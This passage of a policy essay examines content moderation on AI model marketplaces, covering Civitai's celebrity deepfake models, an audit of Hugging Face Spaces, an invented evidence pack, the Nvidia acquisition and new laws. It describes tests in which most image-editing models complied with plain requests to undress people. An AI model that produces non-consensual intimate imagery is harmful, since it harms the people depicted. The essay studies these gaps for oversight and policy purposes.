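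The current policy is fairly strict. It restricts sexual content "created without explicit consent" and any sexual content involving minors, according to an excerpt that ConductAtlas recorded in May 2026. ConductAtlas also says that uploaders must reduce the risk before they post anything that could generate child sexual exploitation material. These rules would justify removing a great many models, so their effect depends on enforcement.

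### Models of real people

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted the models on Civitai made to imitate real people. They found 34,439 tagged "Celebrity" at the end of 2024, which users had downloaded almost 15 million times in about two years. Most were adapters, which a user can train in as little as 15 minutes from about 20 photographs. Some of the people imitated were fairly obscure, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

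For ethical reasons, the researchers did not generate any images, so these counts come from tags and descriptions and don't measure how many people used the models to make sexual pictures. Uploaders tagged 14.5 per cent of the celebrity models "sexy" but only 0.2 per cent "nude", and the researchers suspect that some uploaders worded their pages to stay within the rules. Of about 2,000 models of identifiable people examined more closely on Civitai and Hugging Face, 96 per cent imitated women.

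The result complicates the complaint about self-labelling, because thousands of uploaders had openly told Civitai that their models imitated real people, so those models would have been easy to find. The problem was mainly Civitai's rule, which covered the pictures on a model's page but not what the model could make, so an uploader could comply by choosing modest sample images. Civitai could apparently enforce a rule about the models themselves when it wanted to. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed for photorealistic pictures of minors, and Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse material.

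Hugging Face had the clearer rule because its policy at the time also banned content published without the consent of the people it represents. Hawkins and colleagues looked at two popular families of image models and found 197 models on Hugging Face that imitated real people, compared with 1,884 on Civitai. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because they selected the models somewhat differently on each site.

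In July 2025, after Civitai had banned models of real people, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. They were still there over a week later, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. When Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of addresses, the company removed only some of the models and did not ban the users who had uploaded many of them. Stokel-Walker found that Hugging Face's enforcement of its rule on models for cyberattacks looked just as uneven in 2026.

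### The AI Forensics audit

The most detailed test of Hugging Face's moderation so far is *Unmoderated by Design*, a study of its browser-based applications, called Spaces, by Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) for the European nonprofit AI Forensics. The study examined the applications' safeguards, what the models behind them would do, and what people asked for.

They first collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of task and had a language model read the source code of those that produced images or video. Of nearly 500 Spaces, 3 per cent had code to check the output, and none had code to check a user's prompt or picture. Those that checked the output mostly used the safety filter that comes with Stable Diffusion.

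A language model can misread code, and the code would not show any platform-wide moderation by Hugging Face. Popular Spaces may also differ from the rest of the 1.5 million. Still, the figure is so low that a few misreadings would hardly change it.

Bouchaud and Semenzin then asked each of the nine models behind the leading image-editing Spaces, in plain words, to undress a person in an AI-generated picture, and seven complied. The sample is small, but refusing a single plain request is a very easy test. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, notes that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests.

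To find out what people ask image-editing Spaces to do, the researchers set up their own, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. These decoys were not well known and did not advertise sexual content. In a week they logged 1,081 different requests in 33 languages, and 73 per cent were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83 per cent sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the picture, nearly always a woman, and 6.7 per cent, or about 50 requests, targeted a minor.

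A second AI model sorted the requests, and the researchers checked only a subset by hand. They chose to record nothing about the senders, so the figures count requests rather than users, and one person who kept getting an error and rewording the request could be counted several times. Famous people appeared in only 3.6 per cent of the requests, but it is unclear how many of the other people were real rather than AI-generated.

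Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73 per cent a lower bound because they had not marketed their Spaces as sexual. That claim is slightly too strong, since people whom other services have refused may be the most likely to try an unfamiliar image editor, which would push the share up. But the decoys do help with the main gap in the code review. If Hugging Face had a platform-wide prompt filter, it let through a great many prompts that it should have stopped.

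### Could Hugging Face filter Spaces?

Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards adopted by some developers of image-editing tools, and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible. Both statements come from *Wired* reporting cited in a July letter to the company from a senior member of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026).

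Hugging Face is right about downloaded models, because it cannot see them run. Spaces run on infrastructure that Hugging Face provides, but a single filter for all of them would still be awkward to build. Each Space is a separate program written by someone outside the company, and it may take input in an unusual form or send the work to another company's servers. Civitai could scan the images people generated on its site more easily because it offered a narrower service.

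Hugging Face could act without reading every prompt. As with the face-swap apps, it could require a filter or test each image editor before listing it. On 5 August, AI Forensics (2026) announced that it had built a prototype that runs such tests automatically, and that a trial on Spaces had found some that could make such images. The prototype would need much more work to run reliably on 1.5 million applications. A developer could also pass the test and then swap in another model, so Hugging Face would have to repeat the test whenever a Space changed. This would take substantial work, but it is possible, and the company could start with the few hundred image editors that people use most.

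## The authors' proposals and what they mean for open-weight policy

Marketplaces moderate badly partly because they employ too few people who can analyse a model. Gorwa and Veale end *Moderating Model Marketplaces* with ideas for increasing the capacity to analyse models, with much of it coming from outside the companies.

### What Gorwa and Veale propose

Marketplaces could start by looking for problem models themselves. A host could scan model names, descriptions and model cards for telling keywords, build a classifier that flags suspicious models for review, and hire "red team" staff to search for harmful models and test them. Keyword scanning would have found Civitai's celebrity models, but it would miss models whose uploaders had learned to give them neutral names. Gorwa and Veale also see little evidence that software can make a serious overall judgement of a model.

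Human review of every repository is not realistic either. Hugging Face gains more than 2,000 repositories a day, so spending half an hour on each would require at least 125 reviewers working eight hours a day, every day of the year. Gorwa and Veale write that platforms "cannot - and should not" try to analyse every model for every harm by themselves, so some of the work has to go to outsiders.

Social media companies already use outside help with moderation. They prioritise reports from trusted flaggers, organisations with recognised expertise in some kind of illegal material, and they pay outside fact-checkers. Some also give researchers access to internal data. A model marketplace has the added difficulty of judging when to believe an outsider whose complaint rests on a technical test, which evidence packs are meant to make easier.

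Gorwa and Veale doubt that a host should enforce whatever licence terms an uploader chooses. At the very least, they say, it should recognise only a pre-approved list of licences with terms that someone could in principle enforce. Falcon's licence, which bans harming living beings, would presumably not qualify. But a host would still have to deal with complaints from the people who issued a licence, so if Hugging Face's account is right, a list might not have kept the Xi Jinping singing model online.

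Gorwa and Veale also want funding for appeals, oversight and counter-notices, in which an uploader formally disputes a complaint. They cite GitHub's legal fund for developers as an example. The case for funding is strong because a host may be sued for wrongly keeping a model up, while wrongly removing a hobbyist's model usually only annoys the uploader. Deleting is therefore the safer choice for the company unless uploaders have an affordable way to object.

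### A worked evidence pack

Gorwa and Veale explain what an evidence pack is for but give no template. The Space in the illustration below and all of its results are invented.

| Part of the pack | What the complainant enters |
|---|---|
| Version | The Space's address, the identifier of the exact version of its code, the model it runs and the date of the test |
| Stated purpose | The page offers to change outfits and backgrounds in photographs. It does not mention nudity |
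| Repeatable test | Four AI-generated pictures of clothed adults, one plain request to undress the person, five attempts per picture, default settings. Result: 17 nude images in 20 attempts. As a control, the Space turned a shirt blue every time |
| Known misuse | Links to two forum threads that recommend the Space for undressing acquaintances, and a statement from one victim |
| Legal ground | The EU ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent, and Hugging Face's own rule on sexual content |
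| Measure sought | Hide the Space now and restore it once the developer adds a filter that blocks nude output. Remove it if there is no filter within two weeks |

The test resembles the AI Forensics audit, in which a six-word request was enough, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. An employee could repeat such a test in a few minutes without a lawyer or a scientist, so the test would probably give the host the specific knowledge that makes it responsible under EU law. Recording the version matters because the Space may have changed by the time anyone checks.

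A pack about a memorised novel would instead need the exact prompts, a minimum length for matching passages, and a control using books the model cannot have seen. Gorwa and Veale expect packs to vary by complaint, and to specify audit methods if courts decide that a model can itself breach copyright or data protection law.

A host might start demanding a full pack from everyone, but someone who has just found a fake nude picture of herself should not have to run twenty tests before anybody listens. A trusted flagger could do the testing for her. Testing whether a model can produce child abuse images would usually be a crime. In November 2025, the British government proposed letting authorised testers, including child-protection charities, do it lawfully.

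### The chokepoint argument

All this effort is worthwhile only if decisions by a few hosts make a real difference. Gorwa and Veale do not set out the argument in steps, but it needs something like these:

1. Most people get open models through a few hosts.
2. Those hosts control which models they list, who can download them and which ones run on their servers.
3. Their rules therefore change what most people can do with open models.
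4. They can judge models fairly, at a cost they can bear.

The leak of Meta's first LLaMA model raises an obvious objection to the claim about dependence. In early 2023, about a week after Meta began taking access requests from researchers, someone put the model on BitTorrent, where users download pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central host to ask to remove it. That November, a marketplace called Shoggoth appeared that used similar peer-to-peer technology. Gorwa and Veale say its makers explicitly designed it to prevent the kind of moderation the paper discusses.

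People can avoid the big hosts, but the premise is only that most don't. A file survives on BitTorrent only as long as people keep sharing it, and few models have LLaMA's following. Hugging Face kept growing after Shoggoth appeared, and Meta released its next Llama model there. Convenience matters a lot, though probably least to people determined to get a banned model.

Hosts lose most of their control over a model once it has been downloaded, so the best time to use that control is before the model becomes popular. Gorwa and Veale mention that hosts could do this by keeping one-click deployment off until someone has reviewed and approved the model. That would not stop an expert, but it would give moderators some time.

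It is harder to show that a host's rules change what people can do, because a rule on one site may just move models to another. In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors, and by July users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Gorwa and Veale had predicted something close to the pressure on Civitai. They expected marketplaces that refuse to moderate to face pressure through payments, advertising and internet infrastructure.

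This result is mixed for the chokepoint argument. The known re-uploads came to roughly 15 per cent of the number of celebrity models that Civitai had at the end of 2024, though the comparison is rough and there may well be other copies on sites that nobody has checked. The 5,000 models also moved to another large marketplace, which could have removed them all under its own rules. The objection to the argument would be stronger if the models had gone to BitTorrent and kept their audience. Nobody seems to have measured the most important outcome, which is whether people made fewer fake images of celebrities after the ban.

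The premise about fairness and cost is the weakest. A host that acts on every plausible complaint will delete legitimate security tools, satire and research models. An efficient removal process also makes a host more useful to a government that wants an embarrassing model removed, and the Xi Jinping removal shows how easily a licence can serve as the excuse. Both problems come from making the chokepoint work well, and better detection does not reduce them. Appeals and published reasons would help, but they also take staff and money.

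### What Nvidia's purchase would change

Hugging Face has had little money for the amount it has to moderate. Nvidia's September 2026 agreement values the company at $12.93 billion, about 86 times its revenue, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*. That implies revenue of about $150 million, or about $50 a year for each model it hosts.

Nvidia could easily afford hundreds of moderators. In the announcement, Huang lists safety and model evaluation among the areas Nvidia can help improve, but gives no budget or number of staff. The purchase could also change the legal expectations for the platform. Gorwa and Veale ask whether small marketplaces should be expected to have the enormous capacity that courts often assume rich social networks have. A subsidiary of Nvidia would find it hard to argue that it lacks the money.

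Neutrality is a bigger worry. Nvidia is the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models, so its subsidiary would be judging complaints about Nvidia's products and those of its rivals. Huang promises that the platform will stay open to models from every developer and that nobody will need Nvidia's chips to use it. His promises cover access, but not who would rule on a complaint against an Nvidia model or whether the uploader of a removed model could appeal to someone independent.

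Nvidia's interests also conflict. It has a reason to leave models up because it sells the chips that run open models, and Huang recently co-wrote an open letter in favour of open weights. But Nvidia needs export licences from the US government, which gives it a reason to help when officials want something taken down. secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), an automated summary of Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator, mentions a new warning to investors that governments might restrict open-source models.

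Regulators still have to approve the deal. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the expected closing date. Regulators could make an independent appeals body a condition of approval, though there is no sign that any of them plans to.

### Which laws reach a host

Hosts have less legal freedom than when Gorwa and Veale were writing, but most of the new law is aimed at somebody else.

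The EU's Digital Services Act applies to hosts, whose liability for illegal content depends on whether they know about it. Hosts of every size must accept notices about illegal content and give reasons when they remove something. Online platforms must also offer an internal appeal and give priority to officially recognised trusted flaggers, unless they are small businesses. Civitai was small enough in 2023 that it might have been exempt from those extra duties. The strictest duties, which include assessing the risks of the whole service and giving approved researchers access to data, start at 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face has about 18 million users worldwide. The law also counts visitors without accounts, so that figure isn't conclusive, but the company is probably well below the threshold. Two of Gorwa and Veale's proposals, trusted flaggers and appeals, are therefore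 already partly law for Hugging Face, while researcher access is probably still voluntary.

The EU AI Act's rules for distributors and open models don't specify which models a marketplace should remove. Distributors are companies that make an AI system available after its provider has put it on the market, which could arguably include marketplaces. But their duties concern high-risk systems, such as software for choosing job applicants, and consist mostly of checking paperwork. The EU has also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, in some cases until August 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Open-source systems are exempt from many of the Act's requirements. Developers of open general-purpose models also have lighter documentation duties, unless a model is capable enough to pose "systemic risk".

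The newest EU measure, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), comes closer. Adopted on 8 July, it amended the AI Act to ban systems that make non-consensual intimate imagery or child abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the ban covers placing such a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act's exemption for open-source systems does not apply to banned practices.

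The ban covers systems designed to make this material, as well as systems that can make it because they lack adequate safeguards. Providers have to include measures such as safe prompt design or abuse detection, according to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026). An image editor with an innocent description can therefore still be illegal. The ban exempts edits that don't expose more of the person's body or change the nature of a sexual act, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes.

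It is less clear whether the ban applies to Hugging Face itself. "Placing on the market" means supplying a system in the EU for the first time, which describes the developer of a Space better than the company that hosts it. The AI Act also treats a bare model as a component that becomes a system when someone adds, for example, a user interface. On that reading, a Space that digitally undresses people is banned, but the weights behind it may not be. The ban could still affect hosts indirectly, through the Digital Services Act. Once a Space is illegal, a well-documented notice gives the host knowledge of the illegal content, and the host must then act or risk liability. The ban therefore makes the evidence pack more useful than it was in 2024.

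The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The digital-rights group EDRi complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers rushed the bans and used the wrong procedure to add them. The day after the ban took effect, people in the EU could still open nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too soon to judge the law. The Commission already seems to be thinking about chokepoints, since it has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they stop such apps from spreading on their platforms, according to Euronews' *UE : l’interdiction des IA de deepfakes sexuels entre en vigueur* (2026). Hugging Face is not among the companies named.

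In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms for user-generated content to remove non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. This duty depends on the platform knowing about the image. The Act probably covers the sample pictures on a model's page, but it does not cover the model that made them, so a victim can get a picture removed while the model stays available to make more.

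Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in 2025, set out an offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted to produce child abuse images. The offence depends on the tool's purpose, so it doesn't cover ordinary image models. Because it includes supply, a host that knowingly kept a model made or adapted for that purpose available would be taking a serious risk.

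### Political pressure on Hugging Face

Politicians have responded faster than regulators. On 30 July 2026, two days after AI Forensics published its audit, Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress, wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive. She asked what review an image-editing Space went through before it became public, and how many Spaces that could make non-consensual intimate imagery the company had found and removed. She also asked whether the company had ever tried to filter prompts or scan outputs, and what had prevented it from doing so.

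These are good questions, and outsiders cannot answer them from public documents. Hassan also asked how someone shown in a fake image could report the tool that made it, which is close to a request for an evidence pack. She set a deadline of 20 August. A letter from one senator can embarrass a company but does not oblige it to answer, and no reply seems to have become public.

In France, Sarah El Haïry, the high commissioner for children, referred the audit's findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal online material (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). That referral has had no public outcome either. It came four months before the EU ban took effect, so a new complaint about the same Spaces would have a stronger legal basis.

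### What hosts can add to open-weight policy

Gorwa and Veale ask how far marketplaces should restrict powerful base models, and at what point misuse of a model should make it less accessible, but they leave both questions for public discussion. Any implications for open-weight policy are therefore inferences from their work.

A host can slow the spread of a harmful model and deter casual users, and it gives victims and researchers somewhere to report problems. It can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Deterring casual users prevents a lot of harm when they cause most of it, as with fake nude pictures. It helps much less against a serious cyberattack, which may need only one skilled group with its own copy of the model.

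Developers would therefore be mistaken to release a model with very dangerous capabilities and count on Hugging Face to deal with any trouble later. Hosts could do more before a release than after it. When a developer uploads a major new model, there may be no public copies yet, and the host could agree with the developer to hold the files back until outside experts have tested them. This would be practical for a few dozen powerful models a year, but impossible for 2,000 repositories a day. A developer in a hurry could still publish the weights on its own website.
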